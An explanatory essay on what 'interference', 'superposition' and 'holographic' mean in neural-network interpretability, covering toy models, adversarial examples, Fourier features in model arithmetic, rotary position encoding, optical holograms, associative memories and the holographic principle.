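Authors use "interference" to mean overlap, cross-talk or certain connections between layers, and sometimes use more than one of these meanings in the same paper. For example, Prieto and colleagues use it for the first condition in their definition of superposition, which requires only a nonzero overlap, and later for the sum in the readout formula. The overlap between French and recipe is 0.707 on every text, but the cross-talk is zero on texts where neither is present. "High" interference could therefore mean that the weights contain large overlaps or that readings were wrong on particular inputs. Large overlaps between features that never occur together may cause hardly any wrong readings.

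Interference has a third meaning when researchers describe a network as connections between features. Suppose one layer represents "recipe" and the next represents "French". The network has no single weight between them, only weights between positions. But we can calculate how much a unit of "recipe" in the first layer changes the reading of "French" in the second, and treat the result as the weight between them. Because features overlap, almost all such weights are nonzero, even between unrelated features. These unwanted connections are called *interference weights*.

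Catastrophic interference is a separate phenomenon, in which training a network on something new changes weights that an old skill depended on, so the network loses that skill. Overlap and cross-talk, by contrast, occur in a network whose weights no longer change.

### Separating real weights from interference weights

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) reinterprets the 2022 toy model as a very simple circuit that should copy each feature to itself. The model has 100 features in 20 dimensions, and each feature is present on 2% of inputs. The circuit has 100 × 100 = 10,000 weights between features, but copying requires only the 100 that connect each feature to itself.

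One way to separate real weights from interference weights is to set one weight at a time to zero and measure the change in the loss. A weight counts as real if removing it raises the loss by more than 0.0001. An alternative definition compares each weight with its value in an ideal circuit and treats the difference as interference. The two definitions don't always agree, because the second can split one weight into a real part and an interference part, whereas the first puts the whole weight in one class.

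When Olah and colleagues trained a second model from a different random start, the real weights were clearly positive in both models, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. They had stopped training early because this reproduced patterns that researchers had seen in a small language model. With full training, the real weights agreed perfectly, while the interference weights formed a more regular pattern but still differed between the models.

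One could ignore the small weights in this model, but that doesn't always work. In the small language model, a feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, had real and interference weights of similar sizes. Olah and colleagues therefore built a second toy model with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated circuit to copy. Its real and interference weights also overlapped in size.

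Testing every weight is impractical for a large model. Ten million features in each of two layers would have 100 trillion weights between them. To identify real weights with less computation, Olah and colleagues tried measures such as a weight's size, its average effect and how often it has an effect. These measures looked more promising when judged by how much of the total effect on the loss they captured than by how many real weights they found, because missing an unimportant weight does little harm.

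They compare the note to preliminary results shown at a lab meeting and ask readers to treat its claims with "significant caveats and low confidence throughout". They also aren't sure that one can ignore interference weights when checking whether a model is safe. The loss test averages over ordinary inputs, so a weight that fails it can still matter on an unusual input. Interference weights do affect what the network computes, and calling them noise means only that they don't help with the task.

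### When overlap helps

Cross-talk is pure error if the features are independent. But if two features tend to occur together, one is evidence for the other, and a network can use that evidence.

Suppose the words "Lennon" and "McCartney" always occur in the same texts, and a layer of width 1 gives each the direction 0.707. A text with both gives h = 1.414. The reading for "Lennon" is 0.707 × 1.414 = 1, which is correct, but half of it is signal and half is cross-talk from "McCartney". If a text contained "Lennon" alone, both readings would be 0.5, which is too low for "Lennon" and too high for "McCartney".

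This arrangement also uses smaller weights. The squared lengths of the two directions add up to 1, compared with 2 for two directions of length 1. In general, if the values of d features vary in only m independent ways, a linear network can recover them all with a total squared length of m instead of about d. *Weight decay*, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours helpful overlap.

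Prieto and colleagues tested this on real text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out words such as "the", and listed which of them occurred in each block of 20 lines or paragraphs. They then trained the ReLU network from the 2022 toy model to compress and reconstruct these lists. The true features are known, as in a toy model, but their correlations come from real text.

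In the trained network, "December" raised the reading for "Christmas" when both words were present. When all twelve months were present, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancelled, so a list of months didn't produce a false "Christmas". Although the months overlapped, a linear readout recovered them with an R² of 0.98.

The words connected with the Beatles are even clearer evidence that cross-talk can help. The network recovered almost nothing from lists that contained only one of these words (an R² near 0), but its R² on real text was above 0.5. It read "Beatles" better in 81% of the test samples that contained the word than it did when the word appeared alone. If cross-talk were always harmful, a word should be easiest to read by itself. The network still needed its ReLU and negative constants to suppress false readings in texts that mentioned related subjects but not the Beatles.

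The network used this kind of overlap more when it was narrower. At a width of 200, words formed clusters by meaning, such as sports or names. The clusters were weaker at a width of 800, but came back when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay.

They call helpful overlap "constructive interference", a term from optics. There it means that the combined wave is stronger than the separate ones, regardless of what anyone wants to detect. In the network, it means that cross-talk moves a reading towards the correct value, so the same contribution of 0.5 from "McCartney" is constructive if "Lennon" is in the text and an error if it isn't.

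Interference is therefore not always harmful in this network, but it isn't clear how far the result extends. The network only reconstructs lists of words, without their order, and Prieto and colleagues can't yet fully explain when a network uses helpful overlap rather than filtering by the ReLU. The task also matters. Stevinson and colleagues found that a toy classifier that had to pick the class with the most evidence gave orthogonal directions to pairs of features that occurred together. This is probably because the classifier can pick only one of two classes present at once, and interference between them makes their evidence harder to compare, whereas two related words can both be present in a text.

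Ivanov and colleagues make a related distinction between *incidental* and *structural* interference. Interference is incidental when unrelated features, such as marine biology and abstract algebra, share dimensions because they rarely occur together. It is structural when features share dimensions because they are related, as the days of the week are. On this view, decomposing activations into independent features loses information when the interference is structural.

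Ivanov and colleagues give an invented example with five features in three dimensions. The features for rock, paper and scissors lie in a plane, 120° apart, and those for heads and tails point in opposite directions along the remaining axis, so the two games don't interfere with each other. To find such groups without knowing which features belong together, they analyse the matrix WWᵀ, which doesn't depend on the order in which the features are listed.

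The angles alone can't show whether the interference in this illustration is structural or incidental, because toy models learn the same 120° arrangement for three unrelated features. The overlaps also don't show that rock beats scissors, because all three are −0.5 and an overlap is the same in both directions. That rule would have to be in the weights that use the features. *Spectral Superposition* proves results about which arrangements form only for the toy model, but its measurement methods apply to any weight matrix.

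### Adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input with a small change, often invisible to a person, that makes a network give a wrong answer. Overlap between features could explain why such small changes work. On ordinary inputs, the many small contributions to a reading mostly cancel, but an attacker can choose changes whose contributions all have the same sign and so add up.

In a layer of width 4,096 with 128,000 random feature directions, the squared overlaps of one direction with all the others add up to about 31. If an attacker can change the feature values by a vector of length 0.1, changing one feature alone raises that feature's reading by 0.1. Changing the other features instead, in proportion to their overlaps with it, raises the reading by 0.1 × √31, or about 0.56, although a typical feature changes by only 0.0003. This assumes that the attacker can raise or lower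 every feature independently, which may not be possible by changing the pixels of an image.

The pentagon shows how such an attack changes a decision. Suppose the correct class is the feature with the largest value, and the network chooses the feature with the largest reading. With the values (1, 0.8, 0, 0, 0), the first two readings are 1.247 and 1.109, so the network correctly chooses the first class. Raising the third feature from 0 to 0.15 changes these readings to 1.126 and 1.155. The network now chooses the second class, though the first feature still has the largest value.

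Stevinson and colleagues derived the most effective small change for networks of this kind. To favour class k over class j, each input should change in proportion to the dot product of its direction with wₖ − wⱼ. They then ran a standard attack algorithm, which does not use the overlaps, to find changes that fooled trained toy classifiers. These changes had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted ones. When the layer was wide enough to give every class its own dimension, none of 1,000 attempts succeeded.

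The same theory explains why an attack on one network often works on another. The best attack depends only on the dot products between feature directions, so two networks with the same dot products have the same weakness, even if one network's directions are rotated relative to the other's. When the features were uncorrelated, networks trained from different random starts arranged them differently and only 5% of attacks transferred, compared with 98% when correlations forced the features into the same circular order.

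The evidence from image classifiers is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which apply the architecture of language models to pictures, with a narrow layer before the final readout. For a classifier with ten classes, they used the overlaps to predict how an attack would affect the eight classes not involved in it. An attack that changed the classification from truck to car, for instance, also lowered the score for horse and raised the score for ship. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had width 2, and 0.16 when it had width 10.

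This shows that overlap shapes the attacks, but not that it makes them possible. Shi and colleagues note that the classifiers' resistance to attack stayed low and roughly flat as the width changed. If overlap were the main cause, a wider layer should have helped considerably. The measurements also cover only the directions of the final classes, not features inside the network. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

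*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis trained toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and varied how sparse the features were. Models with more superposition were easier to attack, except that vulnerability dipped markedly when the features formed antipodal pairs. They don't explain the dip, but it suggests that the arrangement of the feature directions matters as well as their number. They also tested the reverse effect and found that training the models on attacked inputs, a standard defence called adversarial training, reduced superposition.

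They tested only the second direction in ResNet18, an image-recognition network, because nobody can yet adjust superposition directly in a realistic network. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained versions more accurately. They took this as a sign of less superposition and couldn't think of another explanation. But this is weak evidence, because activations that vary in simpler ways would also be easier to reconstruct, however much their features overlap. Shi and colleagues describe contrary evidence from Bereska and colleagues, who estimated the number of features from how evenly activity spread over an autoencoder's latents and found that adversarial training sometimes increased that number.

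Adversarial training may reduce superposition in toy models simply because some features are too small to withstand an attack. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) gave 30 features values of up to 6 and the other 70 values of up to 0.2. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 small features, while ordinary training kept all 100 when the features were sparse enough. Elimadi attributes this partly to harmful overlaps between features, but the matrix given for measuring them compares the layer's dimensions, not its features. At the highest sparsity tested, an attack had a length of about 0.9, several times the largest value a small feature could have, so it could swamp the small features even in a network with no overlap.

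## Recognising networks whose numbers do behave like waves

Some networks contain numbers that rise and fall regularly and have a phase. In these networks, "constructive interference" means nearly what it means in optics, and a reader who dismissed it as a metaphor would miss how the networks work. "Interference" fits the overlap between the French and recipe directions only loosely, because nothing in that overlap corresponds to delaying a wave.

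### Adding on a circle

Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because a clock starts again after 12. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. It had one layer, a width of 128 and 512 ReLU neurons, and was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. At first it only memorised those pairs. After about 10,000 passes through them, it began to answer the other pairs correctly, a delayed success that researchers call grokking.

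The method it had learned is easier to follow modulo 7. If the numbers 0 to 6 are spaced equally around a circle, 51.4° apart, a network can add 5 and 4 as follows.

1. It replaces each number with the cosine and sine of its angle. The number 5 is at 257.1°, which gives (−0.223, −0.975), and 4 is at 205.7°, which gives (−0.901, −0.434).
2. It combines these into the cosine and sine of the total angle, using the identities cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β and sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β. The result is (−0.223, 0.975), which is at 102.9°, the position of the number 2. The full turn has dropped out, as it should, because 5 + 4 = 9 and 9 − 7 = 2.
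3. It takes the dot product of this result with the cosine and sine of every possible answer. Each dot product is the cosine of the angle between the two, so the answer 2 scores 1, and its neighbours, 1 and 3, score 0.62.

The second step multiplies values that depend on different inputs, so it needs the nonlinear parts of the network. These are the ReLU neurons and *attention*, the operation a transformer uses to copy information from one position in the text to another.

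One circle already gives the highest score to the right answer, but with 113 numbers its neighbours would score 0.998, which leaves very little margin. The network therefore uses several circles. A circle's *frequency* is how many times the numbers go round it before they repeat, so each step is twice as long at frequency 2 as at frequency 1. Modulo 7, there are three different frequencies, and the scores add up like this:

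| Steps from the right answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

Each column is a wave over the possible answers. All three waves peak at the right answer and largely cancel everywhere else. Nanda and colleagues write that the cosines "constructively interfere" at the right answer, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this the "constructive interference trick".

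The term "interference" fits here, though the network adds waves of different frequencies and uses their sum, whereas light from two slits has a single frequency and its brightness depends on the square of the sum. A short pulse of sound is a closer physical comparison, because it is a sum of waves of many frequencies that are in step at only one moment.

The network for 113 numbers used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Frequency 14 alone would barely separate the right answer, which scores 1, from the one 8 steps away, which scores 0.998. Each step is 14/113 of a turn, so 8 steps make 112/113 of a turn. At frequency 35, that wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two waves separates it clearly from the right one. If all five waves had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answers, 16 steps away, about 2.6. Complete cancellation would take all 56 frequencies,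 just as it took all three modulo 7. But the network only needs a clear gap, because it can scale up its scores so that the softmax gives nearly all the probability to the highest one.

Every frequency has a near miss of this kind, because some number of steps always comes equally close to a whole number of turns, so no particular set of frequencies is essential. When Nanda and colleagues repeated the training from four other random starts, the networks used three or four frequencies, and different ones each time. With other sizes, moduli and training methods, they used two to nine. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds the same kind of circles in networks without attention, and traces each neuron's frequency to its random starting weights.

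### Removing the waves

Regular patterns in the weights could be a by-product of training, so Nanda and colleagues also changed the network and measured the loss. The loss was originally about 0.00000024, and removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised it considerably. Removing any other single frequency did not raise the loss, and removing all the others at once lowered it by 70%.

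The step from the neurons to the scores depended almost entirely on ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies. Without these directions, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple expression in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance, and replacing the real values with the calculated ones raised the loss by only 3%.

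### Three questions for a claim about waves

A reader can test a claim that a network computes with waves by asking three questions.

1. Is there a periodic variable? Some number in the network must repeat when a property of the input, such as the number to be added, increases by a fixed amount.
2. Can somebody measure its phase? There must be a fixed procedure for getting an angle from the activations, such as a pair of directions that give its cosine and sine.
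3. Does shifting the phase change the output as predicted? Turning the angle by one step should move the answer by one step.

Without all three, the wave picture adds nothing to a description in terms of directions and dot products. The answer to the first question is no for the French and recipe examples, because nothing repeats as a text's French value grows.

The modulo-113 network passes the test. Its ten directions give the phases, and the formula predicts that adding 1 to either input moves every crest by one answer. A weighted sum of five such cosines explained 95% of the variance in the scores over all pairs of inputs. One could also describe this network without waves, as 113 answers whose directions overlap in ten dimensions, but the wave picture adds that the overlap between two answers depends only on how many steps apart they are.

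To show how a network adds, one also has to find where it combines the phases. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) makes this point about networks that generate a picture of the answer. Combining the phases requires multiplying a sine or cosine of one input by a sine or cosine of the other, so finding periodicity "somewhere in the network" isn't enough. The study finds the separate factors after attention and their products in the next layer.

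### Waves in language-model arithmetic

Ordinary addition doesn't start again at 113, so a language model has a less obvious reason to use circles for it. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found early evidence that one does. They further trained GPT-2-XL, a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, to add numbers up to 260. They then used a Fourier transform to split the model's scores for all possible answers into waves. The strongest short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. For 15 + 93, the five largest waves together were enough to pick out 108. Zhou and colleagues call the scores "superpositions" of these waves, in the sense of linear superposition.

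Short waves determine only the last digit, so longer waves have to determine the rest. For example, waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 that all have a crest at 108 add up to 3 there, but they also add up to 3 at 98 and 118. At numbers with a different last digit, the sum is at most 0.5.

The errors are consistent with these separate roles for the two kinds of layer. When Zhou and colleagues removed the long waves from the outputs of the neuron layers, the model's answers were off by 10, 50 or 100. When they removed the short waves from the attention outputs, the errors were smaller than 6. Accuracy fell from 99.7% to 27% when they removed the short waves from both kinds of layer, and to 6% when they removed the long waves from both instead.

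They also report that all of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's addition errors were multiples of 10, and suggest that these models use similar waves. This is weak evidence, since a person who forgets to carry a 1 also makes an error of 10.

A strong peak in the spectrum of a network's number embeddings doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can read the corresponding remainder from them. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every pretrained language model they examined, and also in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text. They then trained linear probes to read the remainder after division by 10, which is the last digit. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the probe scored 85 for a transformer. It did no better than guessing for an LSTM, an older type of network, trained on the same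 text, even though the LSTM's peak at period 10 was larger.

A network's representation of numbers can have a spectral peak at period 10 even if the last digit can't be recovered from it. For example, if each number is represented by its last digit plus three times its number of tens, the spectrum peaks at period 10 because the last digit repeats. But 17, 24 and 31 all get the value 10, so the value doesn't determine the last digit. Fu and colleagues proved more generally that a linear probe needs some spectral strength at the relevant periods, but that no amount guarantees the probe will work.

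### Shifting the phase in a language model

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studies three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters and goes beyond analysing spectra. It describes the activation vector for each number from 0 to 99 as a position on circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, plus a position along a straight line. A circle and a line together make a helix, like a coiled spring.

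To test whether the models use this helix, the researchers gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number and replaced the activation vector at that number with the vector the helix predicts for the right number. This raised the score of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation vector. A fit using powers of the number instead of waves raised it by only 3.09. The circles without the line raised it by 6.83, so most of the effect came from the periodic part. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, so it is unlikely that the shape was merely flexible enough to fit anything.

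Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models add by turning the circles, as the modulo-113 network does. There is good evidence that GPT-J represents both inputs and their sum with these circles, but they couldn't isolate the step that turns the representations of the inputs into that of the sum. They cite two other possibilities. Zhong and colleagues described a different circular method in some one-layer transformers, and Nikankin and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models do arithmetic with many separate rules of thumb. The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

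*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study of the same model, provides the most direct test of phase. It tests Llama on questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Llama adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and only later converts 14 into February. It does not turn August by six steps of 30°, even though it represents the months on a circle. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activations from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem, the model usually output the sum, such as 14 (or sometimes 114), and never a month.

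They then set the phases themselves. "Four months after March" gives the sum 7, which is at 252° on the circle with period 10. Changing that phase to 216°, and the phases on the other circles to match, represents 6 instead, so the answer should change from July to June. The answers shifted towards the predicted ones across months, weekdays and hours. The directions for reading and setting the phases came from ordinary addition problems, so they hadn't been fitted to the calendar questions.

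This answers the third question convincingly, although Feucht and colleagues had to make the circles ten times their original size, which suggests that other parts of the activations still carried the old sum. The experiment also shows why the first two questions aren't enough, since the circle of months is periodic and has a measurable phase, but the model doesn't appear to use it for the addition.

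### Rotary position encoding

Designers can also build phases into a network, as they do in some holographic memories. Many language models contain such phases because they use rotary position encoding, which encodes how far apart two tokens are. *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) calls it a core component of modern transformers.

In attention, the model takes the dot product of each token's *query* vector with the *key* vectors of other tokens. The larger the dot product, the more information the first token receives from the other. Rotary encoding takes the numbers in each query and key two at a time, treats each pair as an arrow, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. This leaves the arrow's length unchanged, as *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) notes, but introduces a phase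 difference into the dot product.

Suppose the query is at position m, the key is at position n, and the arrows turn by θ per token. The formula in *Conformer-based End-to-end Speech Recognition With Rotary Position Embedding* (2021) then amounts to

|q| |k| cos(φ + (m − n)θ),

where φ is the angle between the two arrows before turning. Only the distance m − n matters, so tokens at positions 5 and 3 get the same score as tokens at positions 105 and 103 with the same arrows. The full attention score is a sum of such cosines, one for each pair of numbers, with a different θ for each.

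These cosines can interfere constructively at a chosen distance. For example, two pairs of numbers might have arrows of length 1, one turning by 60° per token and the other by 90°, with starting angles that make both cosines peak at distance 1. The previous token then scores 2, while the current token and the token two places back each score 0.5. The two cosines don't peak together again until distance 13.

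A trained model doesn't have to use every wave its designers provide. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) finds that Gemma 7B uses the highest frequencies to attend to particular positions. It also argues against the common belief that the encoding helps mainly by weakening attention to distant tokens. Overall, the model relies much more on the lowest frequencies, which the paper suggests may carry information about meaning. An arrow that turns by 0.01° per token turns only 10° over 1,000 tokens. If its cosine starts at its peak of 1, it falls only to 0.985, so although the arrow has a phase, the score over that distance is almost an ordinary dot product.

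## Telling apart the optical hologram, the holographic memory and the holographic principle

"Holographic" also has several meanings, which have even less in common than those of "superposition". An optical hologram is a kind of photograph. A holographic memory stores many associations by adding them together in one list or table of numbers. The holographic principle is a conjecture about black holes and how much information fits into a region of space. The memory and the principle are both named after the photograph, but because of different properties.

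### How an optical hologram works

An ordinary photograph records the brightness of the light at each point on the film. Brightness depends on a wave's amplitude but not on its phase, so the film loses the phase, and with it the direction the light came from. The physicist Dennis Gabor found a way to record the phase as well. The optics society SPIE's *Seeing the whole picture* quotes him as wanting "a quite hopeless looking picture, but one which contained the whole information". He called it a hologram, after the Greek word *holos*, meaning "whole".

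With a laser, the method has four steps.

1. The laser lights an object, which scatters some of the light onto the film. This is the *object beam*.
2. Part of the same laser light goes straight to the film without touching the object. This is the *reference beam*.
3. The two beams interfere, and the film records the resulting pattern of bright and dark fringes.
4. Somebody develops the film, takes the object away and shines the reference beam through the fringes. They bend part of the beam into a copy of the object beam, and a viewer sees the object where it used to be.

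Suppose the object beam has an amplitude of 1 at the film and the reference beam an amplitude of 2. The object beam alone gives a brightness of 1 whatever its phase. Adding the reference beam lets the film record the phase as brightness, because the brightness is then 9 where the two beams are in step, 5 where they are a quarter of a cycle apart, and 1 where they are half a cycle apart.

The fourth step is easiest to follow for a single distant point. If the reference beam hits the film straight on and red light with a wavelength of 633 nanometres arrives from a point 30° to one side, the bright fringes are 633/sin 30° = 1,266 nanometres apart, or about 790 per millimetre. The fringes bend part of the reference beam by an angle whose sine is the wavelength divided by the spacing. This ratio is 0.5, so the angle is 30°, and that part of the beam leaves the film in the same direction as the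 original light from the point. A real object has many points, and each adds its own fringes.

The film records the same brightness, 5, whether the light is a quarter of a cycle ahead or a quarter of a cycle behind. It therefore also bends some light 30° to the other side, which produces an unwanted second image. In Gabor's set-up, both beams travelled along the same line, so the second image got in the way of the first. Emmett Leith and Juris Upatnieks separated the images in the 1960s by tilting the reference beam. Their *Progress in holography* describes the reference wave as seeming to "unlock" a three-dimensional replica of the object.

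Gabor had been trying to improve the electron microscope. According to Europhysics News (1972), he planned to record a hologram with electrons and view it with visible light, but he had no suitable source of electrons. He used light for both steps instead to show that the principle worked, and analysed it in three papers between 1948 and 1951. Holography became practical only after the laser was invented.

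### What a piece of a hologram contains

The claim that every piece of a hologram contains the whole picture is often made and is partly true. Light from each visible point of the object normally reaches every part of the film, so each part has fringes from all of those points. Each piece cut from the film acts as a smaller window onto the same scene.

A smaller window offers fewer viewpoints, so the viewer can't move as far to one side to look behind an object in the foreground. The viewer also can't see anything that was hidden from that piece of film.

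The image also becomes less sharp as the piece of film gets smaller. The finest detail it can show is roughly the wavelength times the distance to the object, divided by the width of the film. For red light and an object one metre away, that is about 0.006 mm with a film 10 cm wide, 0.06 mm with a piece 1 cm wide, and 0.6 mm with a piece 1 mm wide. At that distance, the human eye can't separate details much closer than 0.3 mm, so a viewer wouldn't notice the blur unless the piece was narrower than about 2 mm. This may be why the popular saying seems more accurate than it is.

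A piece of a hologram with a hundredth of the film's area has room for only about a hundredth of the information, so it cannot contain everything recorded on the whole film. A larger film is useful because it holds more information.

Even the limited version of the saying depends on how the hologram was made. If the image lies at the surface of the film, as in the small holograms on many bank cards, light from each point of the image reaches only a small patch of film, so cutting the hologram in half also cuts the picture in half.

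### From photographs to memories

Holograms interested memory researchers because one piece of film can store several pictures in the same place. If each picture is recorded with the reference beam at a different angle, the beam acts as a cue, and shining it at one of those angles brings back the matching picture.

In 1963, Pieter van Heerden calculated how much information light could store in a solid. The limit is roughly one bit per square wavelength on a surface and one bit per cubic wavelength in a solid. For red light, that is about 250 million bits per square centimetre or 4 trillion per cubic centimetre. Engineers still call devices that store information this way holographic memories. The name is confusing because these devices contain actual optical holograms.

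In 1968 Christopher Longuet-Higgins extended the holographic idea from light to signals that unfold in time, such as a tune, with a model of memory called the Holophone. Gabor published two notes on models of this kind in the same year. The Holophone splits a signal into its frequencies and records the strength of each. Given part of the signal, it uses this record to reproduce the rest, with some noise. In *Models of Distributed Associative Memory* (1971), Willshaw analysed this recall and found that it was poor when the stored signals were random noise and the cue was part of one of them.

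In 1969, the neuroscientist Karl Pribram suggested in *Scientific American* that the brain might store memories in a similar way to a hologram. The idea appealed partly because of evidence that damage to one area of the brain doesn't erase particular memories, which is hard to explain if each memory is stored in its own place. By 1971, Willshaw was writing that some people drew elaborate parallels between brains and holographic plates.

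### The same recall without waves

The fact that memories survive damage is not enough to show that the brain is holographic, because a memory system can have this property without using waves. In *Non-Holographic Associative Memory*, Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins (1969) claimed that other devices could improve on the features that made the hologram attractive as a model of memory. The best known of these devices is the Associative Net, a grid of input and output lines with a switch, initially off, at every crossing.

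Storing a pair of patterns means turning on the switch wherever an active input line crosses an active output line. With input lines 1 to 6 and output lines a to f, storing the cue 1, 2, 3 with the answer a, b turns on six switches. Storing the cue 3, 4, 5 with the answer b, c then turns on only five more, because the switch between 3 and b is already on and now serves both pairs.

To recall an answer, we activate the input lines in the cue and count how many of them are connected to each output line by a switch that is on. The cue 1, 2, 3 gives a count of 3 for a, 3 for b, 1 for c and 0 for the rest. The net keeps only the outputs whose count equals the number of active input lines, which leaves the correct answer, a and b. This threshold removes the count of 1 for c, which is cross-talk from the other pair, much as a ReLU with a negative constant removes small false readings in a toy model.

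Part of a cue is enough here, since lines 1 and 2 alone give counts of 2 for a and b and 0 for everything else. The net can also work when damaged. If the switch between 2 and a breaks, the full cue gives 2 for a, 3 for b and 1 for c, so lowering the threshold to 2 still produces the right answer. But a lower threshold produces more false answers as the net fills up, so the net can't store as many pairs. Willshaw found that, in general, the nets could tolerate damage and slightly wrong cues but then used their switches less efficiently.

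The Associative Net is surprisingly efficient when it is undamaged and its cues are accurate. With suitable patterns, a large net can store up to about 0.69 bits per switch, compared with 1 in an ordinary computer memory. Willshaw found that all the models that performed well were nonlinear, unlike the Holophone, and needed highly redundant patterns, such as those with only a few active lines.

So the net shares its storage among many memories, recalls a whole from a part and tolerates some damage, without waves, phases or a reference beam. A computer that keeps several copies of each file also tolerates damage, without sharing storage among the files. Finding these properties in a brain is therefore weak evidence that it works like a hologram.

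### What "holographic memory" came to mean

Kohonen (1972) still distinguished simulated holographic memories from the "nonholographic" kind based on a matrix of switches. The distinction has since blurred. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues, 2021) traces distributed representations in general to the idea of a "holographic" alternative to giving each object its own neuron. If a holographic memory is any memory that adds many associations into a shared vector or matrix and retrieves each with a cue, the Associative Net comes very close to being one, despite the title of the 1969 paper. The main difference is that a switch that is already on can't be turned on again.

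A narrower meaning of "holographic memory" stays closer to optics. The useful part of a hologram's brightness pattern is the cross term, the product of the object wave and the reference wave. The film adds up many such products, and shining the reference beam through it multiplies them by the reference wave again, which recovers the object wave. In a holographic memory, a computer multiplies each item by a cue, adds the products together, and later combines the sum with a cue to recover the matching item. The multiplication is usually convolution. *Geometric Analogue of Holographic Reduced Representation* (Aerts, Czachor and De Moor, 2007) describes convolution as the common feature of memory models inspired by holography. Plate's holographic reduced representations use a version whose output is a list of numbers the same length as each input.

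The analogy here is formal in Hesse's sense. It is useful because the equations explain both why the cue works and why other items leave some noise. It doesn't require light or fringes in the computer.

### The holographic principle

According to the holographic principle, the maximum amount of information a box can hold depends on its surface area. If the box becomes twice as long in every direction, this limit quadruples, rather than growing eightfold with the volume as one would expect.

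The argument starts from *entropy*, which measures how many microscopic arrangements a system could have. It is the natural logarithm of their number, and dividing it by 0.693, the logarithm of 2, converts it into bits. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy never decreases. But if hot gas falls into a black hole, its entropy disappears from the outside world. In the early 1970s, Jacob Bekenstein proposed that a black hole makes up for this with an entropy of its own, proportional to the area of its *horizon*, the surface from behind which not even light can escape. Stephen Hawking's calculations then fixed the amount:

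S = A/4,

where A is the area of the horizon in Planck units. One Planck unit of area is the square of the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³³ cm.

In *The World as a Hologram*, Susskind explains how Bekenstein used this to limit the entropy of any region. Suppose a region had more entropy than the largest black hole that would fit inside it, but less energy. Adding matter would turn its contents into that black hole, and the total entropy would fall, which the second law forbids. So the region's entropy can't exceed A/4.

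Counting by volume gives a far larger number because it includes arrangements that gravity makes impossible. Bousso's *The holographic principle* gives the example of a sphere with a radius of 1 cm, which contains about 10⁹⁹ Planck-size cells. With one Planck mass in each cell, the sphere would have a mass of 10⁹⁹ Planck masses. A black hole of that size has a mass of only about 10³³ Planck masses, so the contents would collapse long before all the cells were filled.

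In 1993, the physicist Gerard 't Hooft concluded from this that variables on the surface can describe everything that happens inside, if the interior never has more possible states than the surface can record. In *Dimensional Reduction in Quantum Gravity*, he wrote, "One Boolean variable per Planckian surface element should suffice." A Boolean variable has two possible values. He compared this surface description with a hologram, which stores a three-dimensional image on a two-dimensional surface. The wavelength of light limits how much detail a hologram can contain, and in his comparison the Planck length takes the place of the wavelength.

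In 1995, Susskind described the surface as a distant screen of pixels, each lit or dark. Light rays that meet the screen at right angles connect each object to its image. The image never requires more than one bit per Planck area, even when one black hole is behind another. The gravity of the nearer black hole bends the light, so the farther one appears as a ring around it and the two don't share pixels.

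Under the holographic principle, a surface is supposed to describe its interior completely. An optical hologram records less, since no light from the back or the inside of a solid object reaches the film. *The Holographic Universe* (2016), an article about black holes, therefore overstates what an optical hologram records when it defines one as a photograph that encodes "all the information describing a three-dimensional scene".

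The holographic principle is still a conjecture. Bousso stresses that its simplest form, in which the area of any surface limits the entropy of whatever it encloses, fails for collapsing stars, among other cases. The surviving form counts only the entropy that light rays from the surface pass through before they start to spread apart. It holds in every realistic case that Bousso examined, but it doesn't follow from known laws and may be a coincidence.

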